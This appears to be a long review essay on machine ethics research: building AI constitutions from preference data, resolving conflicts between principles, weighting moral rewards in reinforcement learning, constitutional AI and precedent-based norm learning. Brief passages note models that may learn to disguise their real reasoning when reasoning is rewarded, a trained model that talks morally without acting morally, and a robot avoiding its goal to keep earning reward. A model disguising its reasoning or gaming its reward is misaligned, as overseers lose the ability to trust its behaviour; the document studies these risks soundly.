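A poor choice of cases can also lead to a false principle. In Community Alignment, an emphasis on sustainability lowered a reply's chance of winning by 34 percentage points. After reading examples, Movva and colleagues concluded that sustainability wasn't relevant to what the users had asked. Indifference to the environment seems a less likely explanation, since three quarters of the raters described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. "Avoid environmental advice" would predict these choices well, but it would be a bad principle to follow when someone asks how to dispose of old paint.

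Sometimes a principle accurately describes a preference that is itself a problem. On LMArena, a public website where visitors compare chatbots, refusing a request lowered a reply's chance of winning by 31 points. Visitors often chose an unsafe reply over a justified refusal. A method that described their preferences perfectly would produce a principle against refusing, and developers would have to decide whether they wanted it.

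The scoring makes it even harder for rare but serious concerns to reach the constitution. GCAI has no 10 percent cut-off, but it divides a principle's correct predictions by the number of relevant comparisons plus 9. A principle that is relevant to three comparisons and right about all of them scores 3/12, or 25 percent. One that is relevant to 300 and right about 200 scores 200/309, or 65 percent. The extra 9 keeps a principle from scoring well because of a few lucky predictions, but it also gives a principle about a rare danger a low score, even if it is always right.

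GCAI therefore takes half of its principles from the general statements of values in PRISM instead. A language model splits each statement into principles, and a program groups them. These principles can't be scored by how well they predict choices, so the program favours groups whose principles are close in meaning, using this closeness as a rough sign of consensus.

### Comparing the two constitutions

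Bell and colleagues produced one ten-principle constitution with ICAI and another with GCAI, and showed both to 51 people. For their own use, 41 people preferred the GCAI constitution and 10 preferred the ICAI one. For governing AI across the United States, 40 preferred the GCAI constitution and 10 the ICAI one, with one tie. On moral grounding, 43 rated the GCAI constitution higher and 2 rated it lower.

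The difference almost disappeared when another 50 people rated principles one at a time. They were about equally willing to accept principles from either constitution, for themselves and for the country. Bell and colleagues found no significant difference on six of seven further qualities. The clearest gap was on fairness, where the ICAI principles were rated higher.

Bell and colleagues conclude that a constitution is more than the sum of its parts. Judging from the lists, this may be because people can see what a constitution leaves out only when they read all of it. The ICAI constitution's ten principles include giving a detailed answer, giving detailed information and using a clear structure. Each principle is acceptable on its own, but none of them mentions harm, honesty or bias.

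We can't tell from this survey how much the raters' reasons helped, because the GCAI constitution also drew on general statements from PRISM, which ICAI didn't use, and the two methods group and select principles differently. All 70 of the participants' written explanations that mentioned safety, ethics or fairness favoured GCAI. The general statements could easily account for that, because those themes are so rare in the HelpSteer2 reasons. A fairer test of the reasons would compare ICAI with a version of GCAI that used no general statements. For now, the survey is better evidence for asking people about their values directly than for collecting reasons with each choice. The argument for collecting reasons rests more on examples like the flurk.

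### One constitution, two decisions

A finished constitution doesn't determine what to do when its principles conflict. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) separates three roles that a single language model often performs at once. The *discoverer* proposes the principles. The *annotator* decides separately for each principle whether it applies and, if so, which option it favours. The *executor* combines these results, or "votes", into a decision.

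Suppose a man doesn't want to go to his mother's birthday dinner and asks a chatbot to write her an excuse. Reply A is a message that claims he is ill. In reply B, the chatbot declines to invent an illness and offers a kind but truthful message instead. The constitution has three principles, with the most important first:

| Principle | Vote |
|---|---|
| Don't help anyone deceive others | B |
| Give users what they ask for | A |
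| Spare other people's feelings | A |

If the executor counts votes, reply A wins by two to one. If it follows the highest-ranked principle that applies, reply B wins. A language model that reads the whole list could choose either reply, and nobody could tell which from the list.

The annotator can also change the outcome. If it decides that the mother would be more hurt by finding out about the lie, the third principle favours B and both methods choose B. Repetition can also change a majority vote. If the list contained two more principles similar to the first, such as "be truthful" and "don't make false statements", B would win by three to two. A program that merges similar principles may therefore decide some cases under majority vote, although merging exact duplicates makes no difference under a priority order.

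Clifford and colleagues measured how much the executor matters, using six language models and three datasets of people's preferences. They applied the same principles with a language model and with a simple majority vote. The two methods made the same choice in 73 percent of new comparisons, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. The language model matched people's choices 64.5 percent of the time and the majority vote 60.7 percent. Clifford and colleagues suggest that a language model can fill gaps in a vague list of principles with its own preferences. If so, some of the model's accuracy comes from those preferences, and the constitution explains less of its behaviour than it appears to.

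They also tried a priority order, with the most predictive principles first, and it did slightly worse than majority vote. This is only weak evidence against a moral priority order, because a principle can predict people's choices well without being important, so a preference for bullet points might outrank a ban on deception.

A program can also learn from the data how to combine the votes, for example as a decision tree, a chart of yes-or-no questions that people can follow. Small trees did poorly, and Clifford and colleagues prove a result that may explain why. If 29 principles all vote, any endpoint of the tree that chooses A must come after checking at least 15 votes for A, because otherwise the remaining votes could give B the majority. At most 14 votes are then unchecked, so each such endpoint covers at most 2¹⁴ patterns of votes. A wins in 2²⁸ patterns, so the tree needs at least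 2¹⁴, or 16,384, endpoints for A alone. A priority order needs only 59 endpoints in total, even if some principles don't apply. A tree small enough to read will therefore tend to resemble a priority order, even where counting votes would predict people's choices better.

The annotations also depend on which model makes them. When two models both considered a principle relevant, they agreed on which reply it favoured about 72 percent of the time before Clifford and colleagues improved the principles, and 73 percent afterwards. A single model that repeated the task agreed with itself about 81 percent of the time. So models interpret principles differently, but much of the disagreement would remain even if developers always used the same model.

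Official principles have the same problem. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, adapted 56 rules from Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models. Five models judged whether chatbot replies complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For a rule that replies must show a desire solely for humanity's benefit, at least one disagreed in more than 85 percent of conversations.

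The principles also depend on which model infers them. Clifford and colleagues had DeepSeek v3.1 and GPT-4o mini each infer a constitution from the same PRISM data. The two constitutions predicted people's choices almost equally well, with accuracies of 65.7 and 66.0 percent. But one had principles about understanding the user's concern and the context of personal relationships, while the other included advice on managing cash flow. A developer who saw only one could easily mistake it for the only explanation of what people wanted.

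### Rewriting principles against counterexamples

Clifford and colleagues tried to improve the principles with a method they call ICAI+. It tests each proposed principle on up to 100 comparisons. With their usual settings, it drops a principle that is relevant to less than 2 percent of them or is right less than 55 percent of the time. If a principle is right between 55 and 65 percent of the time, ICAI+ shows the discoverer some comparisons where the principle was right and some where it was wrong. The discoverer then rewrites the principle to correct the mistakes without losing the successes, usually by adding a condition or an exception, and ICAI+ tests the new version in the same way.

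One resulting principle favours specific details about a product's features "except when the prompt requests brevity or a simplified format", which gives the executor more guidance than a general preference for detail would. Another favours accurate instructions unless their correctness is the main concern, in which case the executor should prioritise accuracy. That exception just repeats the rule, so somebody still has to read the rewritten principles to catch such mistakes.

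The gains were modest:

| Measure | ICAI | ICAI+ |
|---|---|---|
| Language model matches people's choices | 64.5% | 65.5% |
| Majority vote matches people's choices | 60.7% | 64.6% |
| Language model and majority vote agree | 73.4% | 78.4% |
| Two models agree on a principle's vote | 72.2% | 73.0% |

The language model's gain of one point is within the margin of error. The improvement in majority voting is more useful, because anyone can check a count of votes, and with ICAI+ counting votes loses almost no accuracy. But the two executors still disagree on more than a fifth of the comparisons.

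He and colleagues rewrote rules for a different purpose, to make interpreters agree. They had one model judge each reply under twelve ways of reading a rule, which they adapted from legal practice. One reads the rule narrowly, for example, and another reads it in light of its purpose. They measured disagreement as entropy:

*D* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*,

where *p* is the share of readings that give a particular verdict. *D* is 0 if all twelve readings agree, 0.41 if they split eleven to one, and 1 if they split evenly. Another model then proposed new wordings, and the researchers kept those that lowered *D*.

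Average disagreement among interpreters fell from 0.265 to 0.027 when a rule that every reply must "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty was changed to say that replies must not "promote or condone" them. Most of the seven people who compared the wordings saw no substantial change in meaning, but the new rule is less strict. A soup recipe, for example, satisfies the new rule but not the old one, because it neither promotes nor opposes torture. The rules were tested on ordinary chatbot conversations, so the interpreters may agree more mainly because nearly every reply now complies. He et al. acknowledge that greater consistency does not guarantee that a rule still expresses what its author intended. The people who gave the original judgements should therefore check any rewritten principle, preferably on cases where the old and new wordings lead to different verdicts.

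### From a list to a working constitution

Developers who start from scratch can avoid some of these problems by collecting better judgements. They can ask for a reason with each verdict, deliberately include rare and serious cases, and ask separately what people value. OpenAI has asked participants to write their own criteria for replies to questions about values, and to rate each criterion from −10 (avoid this) to +10 (do this). Participants didn't see one another's criteria, so developers would need a second round to find out whether others agreed.

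Once they have a list, they have to decide which principles take priority when two conflict. He and colleagues note that legal systems have explicit rules for this, such as the rule that US federal law overrides conflicting state law. A fixed order can be too rigid, as with the robot that always put rescue first, so a priority may need a condition. In the birthday example, the constitution could put honesty above helpfulness except when a lie would protect someone from violence.

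Developers can look for missing priorities before they release the constitution. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) describes more than 300,000 scenarios that force a choice between two values. Researchers gave them to twelve leading models and compared the answers with developers' written specifications for model behaviour. Where the models disagreed strongly, they violated the specifications 5 to 13 times as often. The researchers traced the problems to contradictions between principles, ambiguous wording and a lack of detail. Scenarios on which models disagree are therefore a good place to look for gaps, although models can also agree on a bad answer.

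Developers should also fix which model applies the constitution's principles, what instructions it receives and how it combines the votes. They should specify how to interpret the principles, since He and colleagues found that disagreement among five models was usually at or near its highest when the models received no such guidance. If the developers later replace the model, some decisions will probably change even though the constitution stays the same, so they should rerun the old cases.

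Finally, the people who will live with the constitution should have a chance to approve or reject it. Bell and colleagues describe GCAI's results as candidates only, because the people whose views the program used have never seen the principles it scores. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports one way to consult the public. The company asked more than 1,000 people around the world how its models should behave and compared their views with its Model Spec, its document on the models' intended behaviour. The participants largely agreed with the Model Spec, and the company changed parts of it in response to the disagreements.

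Asking people whether they agree with each principle is not enough. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that people readily endorse abstract principles they have never seriously considered, and that the wording may affect their answers. For instance, "AI should be honest" might get more or less support than "AI should not deceive users". Bell and colleagues' participants also judged whole constitutions very differently from single principles. A better vote would therefore show people the complete list and the chosen executor's decisions in difficult cases. Someone who agrees that honesty comes first may reconsider after reading the message to the man's mother.

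## Training behaviour on the judge's scores

A language model that can judge one birthday message against a constitution can score a million others. Developers can use these scores as rewards to train an agent, without turning the judge's opinions into rules. Because the training changes only the weights of the agent's neural network, nobody can find and delete what the agent learned from a mistaken score. The developers have to correct the scores and train the agent again.

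### How much weight morality needs

The agent usually has a job to do as well, so designers add the two kinds of reward together:

total reward = task reward + *w* × moral score.

The weight *w* sets how many units of task reward one unit of moral score is worth. If *w* is too small, a wrong act that brings a high task reward still gets the highest total reward.

*Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning* (Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which two agents walk to work across a grid and garbage blocks the path of one of them. The blocked agent can throw the garbage aside, which is quick but may hit the other agent, or take it to a bin, which is slower. The moral score is −1 for hitting the other agent and +1 for putting the garbage in the bin. Any of three ways of behaving can be best, depending on the weight. The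 table gives the average task reward and moral score for each, with later rewards counting for less, and the totals under four weights.

| Behaviour | Task reward | Moral score | *w* = 1 | *w* = 5 | *w* = 6 | *w* = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throws the garbage aside regardless | 4.67 | −0.50 | **4.17** | **2.17** | 1.67 | 0.67 |
| Never hits anyone, but is only partly civil | 1.43 | 0.12 | 1.55 | 2.03 | **2.15** | 2.39 |
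| Behaves as civilly as possible | 0.59 | 0.24 | 0.83 | 1.79 | 2.03 | **2.51** |

With a weight of 5, a point of moral score is worth five points of task reward, but the agent still does best by throwing the garbage aside. With a weight of 6, it stops hitting people but has no incentive to be fully civil.

To find a large enough weight, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. List the policies that are best for at least one positive weight.
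2. Pick out the policy with the highest moral score and the runner-up.
3. Calculate the weight at which their totals are equal, and choose a slightly larger one.

In the example, the runner-up earns 1.43 − 0.59 = 0.84 more task reward, and the most civil policy's moral score is 0.24 − 0.12 = 0.12 higher. The weight therefore has to exceed 0.84 / 0.12 = 7. With a weight of 7.1, a simple learning algorithm reached the most civil policy after 5,000 iterations.

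Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues prove that a sufficient weight exists in any finite environment where some policy never breaks a norm and also does as much good as any policy could. The garbage example meets this condition. The proof doesn't cover real dilemmas, such as when a robot can't reach a swimmer without pushing somebody off a bridge, because no policy can then meet both requirements.

### Rewarding acts

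Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, gave moral rewards to the two-billion-parameter version of Google's language model Gemma 2. The model repeatedly played the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each cooperate or defect. Suppose each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 4 while the cooperator gets 0. Each player then scores higher by defecting, whatever the other does, but both score higher if both cooperate than if both defect.

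One reward expressed a duty by taking 3 points from the model whenever it defected against a player who had just cooperated. Another, utilitarian reward was the sum of both players' points. A combined reward gave the model its own points minus any such 3-point penalty.

If the other player cooperates again, betrayal earns 4 − 3 = 1 point under the combined reward, and cooperation earns 3. If the penalty were only 0.5, betrayal would earn 3.5, still more than cooperation, at least in that round. The utilitarian reward needs no weight, because cooperation produces 3 + 3 = 6 points and betrayal only 4 + 0 = 4.

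Training on moral rewards taught the model to cooperate and could undo selfish play the model had learned from points alone. Tennant and colleagues then tested the models on four other games, and some of the moral strategies carried over.

*MoralReason* (An and Du, 2025) objects that the training and test games were too similar to show that the model had learned anything general. *Pedagogical Games* reports stronger evidence. After models were trained with moral rewards on purely numerical games without moral language, their harmful actions in unrelated interactive environments fell by up to 35 percent. This happened only when the training games were public goods games, in which players decide how much to contribute to a pot that benefits everyone, and their complexity suited the model. Games of reciprocity between two players, such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma, did not have this effect.

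A formula can be the judge in these experiments because the game records who did what to whom. Few moral situations outside games have such a record.

### Rewarding the stated reasoning

Two models can choose the same act for different reasons, and a reward based only on the act gives them the same score. An and Du therefore rewarded reasoning as well. They used 680 dilemmas, each with two possible acts, on which human annotators had disagreed. Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned through each dilemma three times, as a utilitarian, in terms of duties and in terms of good character, and chose an act each time. An and Du then trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with a reward for both the chosen act and reasoning in the style of the selected theory.

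On new dilemmas, the model's alignment score rose by 0.757 for utilitarianism and by 0.450 for duties. The scale makes these gains hard to interpret. For each theory *f*, the researchers calculate *s_f*, the model's rate of choosing acts that the theory approves, and convert the three rates into shares that add up to 1:

score for *f* = exp(*s_f* / *τ*) / (sum of exp(*s* / *τ*) over all three theories).

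A small *τ* magnifies differences between the rates. At *τ* = 0.1, a model with a rate of 0.9 for utilitarianism and 0.6 for each of the other theories would get a utilitarian score of 0.91, so we can't tell from a large gain how many choices changed. In the evaluation set, the duty-based verdict also favoured the first act about 75 percent of the time, so a model could do fairly well by preferring the first act. Since Claude supplied the verdicts, the model at best learned the theories as Claude applies them.

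Singh (2026) compared rewards for acts with rewards for reasoning in *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* Three language models played the repeated prisoner's dilemma against an opponent that copied their previous move. One version of each model learned from game points alone, one also received a moral reward for its acts, and one instead received half of a judge's score for its reasoning. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave 0 to 4 points based on how well the model reasoned, whether it kept to its duties and whether its reasoning supported its act, and deducted points for "gamification".

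Singh then tested the models on 200 questions from the ETHICS test set. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Untrained | Game points only | Acts rewarded | Reasoning rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 27 billion parameters | 78.0 | 77.5 | 66.5 | 66.5 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 81.0 | 81.0 | 83.0 | 83.5 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 62.5 | 63.5 | 63.0 | 62.5 |

The largest model got worse at judging right and wrong after either kind of moral training. Singh checked that it still gave clear yes-or-no answers, so the drop came from changed verdicts. Yet the same model chose slightly better acts in 30 short stories about topics like corruption and whistleblowing, and hostile instructions became much less effective at making it abandon its morals. Singh repeated the test with hostile instructions using 205 stories and five training runs. Rewards for reasoning helped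 somewhat more than rewards for acts, and random rewards didn't help at all, which suggests that the content of the judge's scores mattered.

Rewards for reasoning have a practical advantage in this setting because the judge scored the reasoning in every attempt. A reward for acts had little to correct in the largest model, which already cooperated in more than 95 percent of rounds before training. In one run, only 10 of 3,040 attempts earned a positive reward for the act. But the judge's scores are useful only if they vary, and they barely varied for a two-billion-parameter model. Singh concludes that this model learned to talk morally rather than to act morally.

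Nobody checked the judge's scores against human moral judgements, and one research group decided how ethical each act in the stories was. The trained models may have become more moral or more like Claude. The lower marks on ETHICS, whose answers didn't come from Claude, make me doubt that the largest model became more moral.

*Consistency Is Not Validity* gives another reason for doubt. In its experiment, a four-billion-parameter model argued moral dilemmas, judged its own arguments in pairs, and was rewarded for the winning ones. Although the judge rated the quality of arguments much as human annotators did, training made the model's verdicts more consistent without improving its moral judgement.

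### Two robots on the bridge

Dargasz used the method of Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues to train a multi-objective agent for comparison with the robot that learns ranked rules from corrections. The agent received rewards for deliveries and rescues and lost a point for each person it pushed off the bridge. A weight of 0.53 on the moral reward was enough to put morality first from the usual starting position. The weight had to be 3.56 to cover every position, because a robot one step from its destination must still turn back for somebody who is drowning. Dargasz trained the agent for 30,000 episodes with a slightly lower weight of 3.45.

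Over 1,000 test episodes in the main test world, the results were:

| | Rule-learning robot | Multi-objective robot |
|---|---|---|
| Packages delivered | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Episodes that called for a rescue | 631 | 874 |
| Rescues | 631 | 874 |
| People pushed off the bridge | 44 | 0 |

The multi-objective robot pushed nobody because it waited for the bridge to clear. A push carried a one-point penalty, but a short delay reduced the value of a rescue only slightly. With a discount factor of 0.99, for example, a rescue on the sixth step is worth about 0.01 less than one on the fifth. The robot could wait safely because training had adapted it to a world where drowning always took 15 steps.

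In training, the robot had also learned to go to the fixed spot where the person on the southern shore fell in, and to wait there until the fall. This explains why it had more rescues to carry out than the rule-learning robot. An episode ended when a robot delivered its package, and the rule-learning robot often did so before anyone had fallen.

This behaviour has some merit, because a lifeguard who notices that people keep slipping off the same rock and stands next to it does a better job than one who waits to hear a scream. Dargasz grants that, on these results alone, one could call the multi-objective robot's behaviour morally preferable.

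But Dargasz regards both habits as overfitting, learning accidental features of the training world as if they held everywhere. If people fell in at random places, the robot would wait at the wrong spot and deliver its package late for nothing. If people sometimes drowned sooner, its pause at the bridge could let someone drown. The rule-learning robot goes to the rescue when someone is in the water, and the judge who taught it to put rescue first didn't know about the 15-step limit.

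Dargasz trained both robots in a world with two bridges, then moved the dangerous spot to test how they coped with the change. The multi-objective robot carried out all 877 necessary rescues before the move, but only 61 of 791 afterwards. To repair it, Dargasz had to calculate a new weight and train a new agent for another 30,000 episodes. The rule-learning robot failed in three quarters of its rescues after the move, but needed only a new rescue network.

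So the rule-learning robot had also overfitted, in the part that carries out a rescue. Its ranking of duties didn't depend on the training world, which is an advantage, but that ranking also led it to push 44 people off a bridge when waiting a moment would have saved everyone. The comparison shows that a robot can't tell a lasting pattern from an accident if it has only seen one world. I don't think it shows that foresight is a fault.

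The obvious remedy is to train the multi-objective robot in worlds where the place and the drowning time vary. Dargasz says the method of Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues can't be applied to such worlds. Their garbage example includes some chance, so the main obstacle may be calculating the weight. On a nine-by-nine map with three bridges and four people, that calculation exceeded Dargasz's two-hour limit.

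Another of the robot's habits was clearly an accident of training. On a different map, Dargasz placed the multi-objective robot right beside its destination while somebody needed help, and the robot walked around the destination instead of stepping on it. Delivering the package would have ended the episode before the robot could earn a reward for the rescue.

Always putting morality first may also be too strict on that map. The person in the water couldn't get out but was in no danger of drowning, and a slightly longer route would have let the robot deliver its package on the way. Both robots took the shortest route to the person. Dargasz thinks the detour would probably have been permissible, but neither design allows it. The weight makes any moral gain worth more than the delivery, and the rule-learning robot switches to its rescue network as soon as someone is in the water.

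### AI judges with written principles

A formula can score moves on a grid, but a conversation needs a judge that understands language. Constitutional AI uses a language model guided by written principles. In Anthropic's original version of 2022, the training had two stages:

1. The model answered provocative requests, criticised its own answers in the light of a principle and rewrote them. The developers then trained it on the rewritten answers.
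2. The new model wrote two answers to each request, and an AI judge chose the one that fitted a principle better. These choices trained a second model to give any answer a score, which served as the reward for reinforcement learning.

People still compared answers for helpfulness, but the AI judge now compared them for harmlessness. The earlier survey by Tennant and colleagues lists the Declaration of Human Rights and the rules for DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow as sources of principles.

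Anthropic has since widened the document's role. In January 2026 it published a new, much longer constitution and said that its Claude models use the text to produce several kinds of training data. These include conversations where the constitution is relevant, answers that follow it and rankings of possible answers. The new text also includes reasons for much of its guidance, which Anthropic hopes will help models apply it to situations nobody foresaw.

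OpenAI described a related method, deliberative alignment, in December 2024. It teaches reasoning models the text of the company's safety policies, so that they can recall the relevant passage and think about it before they answer. During reinforcement learning, a judge model that can read the policies scores the answers. Singh's experiment rewarded the model's reasoning, but OpenAI hides the reasoning from the judge at this stage, because rewarding good-looking reasoning might teach the model to disguise its real reasoning.

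AI judges are cheaper than people, but training may need so many scores that even an AI judge is expensive. *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?* (2026) describes a way to reduce the cost on MoReBench, a set of moral questions for which people wrote criteria, such as whether an answer considers everyone affected. GPT-5 normally scores an answer by deciding which criteria it meets and adding up their weights. This was too slow and expensive for training, so the researchers had GPT-5 score a varied collection of answers and trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters to predict those scores. The small model then supplied the rewards for training the agent. The agent therefore learns from the small model's errors too, and its rewards are two steps removed from the people who wrote the criteria.

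### Learning from a few human judgements

People can still act as judges if the agent makes good use of each judgement. *Human-Guided Moral Decision Making in Text-Based Games* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for this called HuMAL. It was tested on Jiminy Cricket, a collection of text adventure games in which annotators have labelled the morality of the actions a player can take. These games are a hard test because an agent can often make progress by stealing or hurting someone.

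Shi and colleagues note that language models have some moral awareness, but that morality is too complex, and too much of it goes unsaid, for a model to be reliable in every setting. Their method, HuMAL, therefore learns a person's values as the person and the agent work together. With a small amount of feedback from simulated judges and real people, agents behaved less immorally in a variety of games and also played better, so moral training doesn't have to make an agent worse at its task.

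HuMAL also adapted to people with different values. This is useful in a game, where only the player is affected, but a robot on a public bridge would need some protection against an owner who doesn't mind if strangers get wet.

### Many reasons in one number

Most of these designs are open to Knoks and Slavkovik's objection that a single moral reward can represent only one respect in which an act is good or bad. Ghasemi and Crowley (2025), in *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, add that a single reward hides the trade-offs between moral considerations. Suppose an answer to a moral question can meet three criteria, with weights of 3, 2 and 1. An answer that meets only the first criterion scores 3, and so does an answer that meets only the other two. The first answer might protect a child from harm and the second might be polite and practical, but the training algorithm receives the same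 reward for both.

Ghasemi and Crowley also point out that moral objectives usually have no common scale, so the result depends on the units. In the garbage example, the weight had to exceed 7. If the designers had counted task rewards in tenths of a point, it would have had to exceed 70 for the same situation. The weight therefore doesn't measure how much civility matters.

One alternative is to keep a separate reward for each value for as long as possible. A designer can then see all the policies that can't do better on one value without doing worse on another, and choose among them. This makes the trade-off visible but doesn't settle it. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues also begin with separate rewards, but then combine them so that an ordinary learning algorithm can use them.

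Another proposal subtracts a penalty when the agent departs from a template of virtuous behaviour:

objective = expected reward − *λ* × distance from the template,

where the distance is the average squared difference between the agent's probabilities of choosing each act and the template's. In a test in a role-playing game, an agent chose the virtuous act more often as *λ* increased. But the distance is a single number too, and somebody still has to write the template and pick *λ*. Ghasemi and Crowley wonder whether any agent that learns by reinforcement can avoid reducing its ethical guidance to one number in the end.

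The reply is that rewards can guide an agent where no rule applies. According to Tennant and colleagues, one advantage of learned morality is that it can extend to some situations the agent has never met. Ghasemi and Crowley themselves describe rule-based methods as brittle when circumstances are new or ambiguous. A robot whose rules use only the labels "on the bridge" and "drowning" will go past someone trapped in a burning car, however well it ranks those rules. A judge that can read a description of the fire can score the robot's response immediately.

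This is a strong argument for using scores in open-ended settings such as conversation, where nobody could list every relevant fact in advance. But how well the trained behaviour carries over to new situations has to be tested, and results so far vary widely. Training on public goods games improved behaviour in unrelated environments, while moving a dangerous spot a few squares made most of a robot's rescues fail. Developers can also keep more information than the agent receives. The small judge trained on GPT-5's marks predicts a verdict on every criterion as well as the total, so developers who store those verdicts can at least see which considerations earned the reward.

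## Keeping new judgements consistent with earlier ones

The robot on the bridge now ranks rescue above waiting. A month later, it finds one person drowning and another blocking its way. It rushes to the rescue and knocks the second person into the water. The judge, who may be tired or may be someone else this time, tells the robot that it should have waited because a person was on the bridge. Since the robot was following its rescue rule, it now also ranks waiting above rescue. This makes the ranking circular, as it was at the canal, so the robot is again free to ignore both people, even though the judge put a person's safety first in both verdicts.

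Baum and colleagues leave inconsistent feedback to future research. Dargasz's experiments could not test how a circular ranking affects a robot, because the judge was a program that could not contradict itself.

If the robot always keeps its old ranking when a new judgement conflicts with it, the judge can never correct an early mistake. If it always adopts the latest correction, its priorities can change with the judge's mood. Both rules also assume that the judge answered the same question twice. There may have been five people on the bridge the second time, in which case both verdicts could be right.

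### What a decided case commits a judge to

Courts in common-law countries face the same difficulty, because they have to respect earlier decisions, or precedents, in cases that are never quite the same. Under John Horty's *reason model* of precedent, a later decision must be consistent with how earlier courts weighed the reasons before them (Horty and Bench-Capon, 2012, *A factor-based definition of precedential constraint*).

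Canavotto, in *Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases*, gives the exact definitions. A case consists of a set X of relevant facts, each favouring one of two sides, together with an outcome and a stated reason R. The reason contains one or more facts from X that favour the winning side. The case then establishes the priority

U < V whenever U ⊆ X and R ⊆ V,

where U is any set of facts favouring the losing side and V is any set favouring the winning side. In words, the stated reason outweighs every combination of opposing facts that was present, and any larger reason that includes it does so too. A collection of cases, or case base, is consistent if it never yields both U < V and V < U. A judge may add a new decision only if the case base stays consistent.

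Imagine an AI therapist whose first patient has a plan to take an overdose. The therapist has promised to keep the conversation private, and it would have to reveal sensitive data to get help. The judge rules that it must disclose the plan because of the risk of harm. This single decision creates three priorities:

- risk outweighs the promise;
- risk outweighs the sensitive data;
- risk outweighs the promise and the sensitive data together.

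A second patient presents the same risk, and the therapist has made the same promise, but no sensitive data are involved. Ruling for secrecy because of the promise would rank the promise above the risk, which contradicts the first priority on the list. The judge therefore has to require disclosure again. This decision adds no new priority, since the case base already ranks the risk above the promise.

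A third patient presents the same risk, has the same promise, and is competent to decide and refuses to let the therapist tell anyone. Nobody has yet weighed a refusal, so the judge has several options:

| Decision | Priorities it would create | Consistent with the first case? |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose, because of the risk | Risk outweighs the promise, the refusal, and both together | Yes |
| Keep the secret, because of the promise | The promise outweighs the risk | No |
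| Keep the secret, because of the refusal | The refusal outweighs the risk | Yes |
| Keep the secret, because of the promise and the refusal together | The promise and the refusal together outweigh the risk | Yes |

The reason a judge gives for one decision can constrain later ones. If a fourth patient refuses disclosure but has received no promise, a judge who relied on the refusal alone must now protect the secret, while one who relied on both the promise and the refusal can still decide either way. A judge can therefore limit a decision's effect on later cases by stating a fuller reason.

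The model also leaves open any combination of facts that no judge has considered. If the risk outweighed a promise in one case and sensitive data in another, the model still wouldn't settle the case of a patient where both were involved. Horty and Bench-Capon add that the number of facts on each side should not matter. One fact may easily outweigh several, and whoever describes the case decides whether to count something as one fact or as three.

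In the bridge example, this test would have flagged the second correction. The first verdict established that a drowning person outweighs a person on the bridge, and the second would establish the reverse. The system could then ask the judge what was different. If the judge answers that five people were on the bridge, the designers can add "several people on the bridge" as a fact. The judge can then give that fact as part of the reason for waiting, which allows both verdicts to stand.

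### Building up norms decision by decision

In 2022 Canavotto and Horty proposed that machines could acquire their norms in this way. *Piecemeal knowledge acquisition for computational normative reasoning* (Canavotto, 2023) describes the resulting body of norms as piecemeal, distributed and responsive to particular circumstances, and suggests a robot childminder as one application. Nobody has to write the robot's rules in advance, several people can contribute decisions, and the norms stay readable.

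The proposal inspired the update that Baum and colleagues use, but their robot stores only its rules and rankings, not the facts behind each correction.

The example of two parents with a robot childminder shows both the appeal of the method and its drawback. The father thinks the child should do homework before seeing friends, and the mother disagrees. If the question first comes up on the father's evening, his ruling binds both parents until one of them finds a relevant difference in a later case. The child is treated consistently, but the rule depends on which parent was at home when the question first came up.

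The parents can also end up with priorities that neither of them holds. Say they make four decisions about whether the child may go out:

- The father keeps the child in because homework outweighs waiting friends.
- The mother lets the child out because sunshine outweighs homework.
- The father keeps the child in because a cold outweighs sunshine.
- The mother lets the child out because waiting friends outweigh a cold.

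The priorities form a circle, so nobody who ranked all four reasons in a single order could accept them. Yet the case base passes the consistency test, because no two decisions compare the same reasons. This circle is less of a problem than the one on the bridge, because when all four facts are present, the childminder may still keep the child in because of the homework and the cold, or let the child out because of the friends and the sunshine. But a case base can pass the test without reflecting a coherent view of what matters.

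The method also needs someone to describe each case in terms of the right facts. Horty and Bench-Capon acknowledge that real judges rarely name such facts explicitly. Researchers who modelled American trade-secrets law found some of the relevant facts in a standard legal treatise, but there is no comparable treatise on the duties of an AI therapist.

Each fact must also always favour the same side. Alcaraz and colleagues point out that some philosophers, known as holists, reject this, because a fact that counts for an act in one situation may count against it in another. Horty and Bench-Capon answer that a combination of facts can be treated as a separate fact with its own weight, which works once somebody has noticed the combination. For example, if hot weather favours jogging and wet weather counts against it, but hot and wet weather together favour it, then "hot and wet" is a third fact.

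A further limitation, which matters more for robots, is that the reason model has only two sides, like a lawsuit. A robot near a swimmer, a fire door and a lost child could do at least three things. Designers could treat each act as a separate yes-or-no question, but the robot might then get three answers that it cannot carry out together.

### When the precedents already conflict

Large case bases are seldom consistent. Horty and Bench-Capon cite research showing that a single theory can rarely explain every decision in a large collection of legal cases. No decision could pass the original test if the case base were already inconsistent, because the contradiction would remain whatever the judge decided.

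Canavotto studies a more general test, suggested by Horty, under which a decision must not add new contradictions to the case base. If the case base is consistent, this test gives the same results as the earlier one. Canavotto proves that if the case base is inconsistent, a judge always has at least one permissible decision and never faces two contradictory obligations.

Canavotto illustrates the test with people who moved abroad and asked to change their tax domicile:

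| Person | Facts against the change | Facts for the change | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mr A | Only one month abroad | Permanent job abroad | Refused, because of the short stay |
| Mrs B | Only one month abroad | Permanent job and bank account abroad | Granted, because of the job |
| Mr C | Only one month abroad, house in home country | Permanent job abroad | To be decided |

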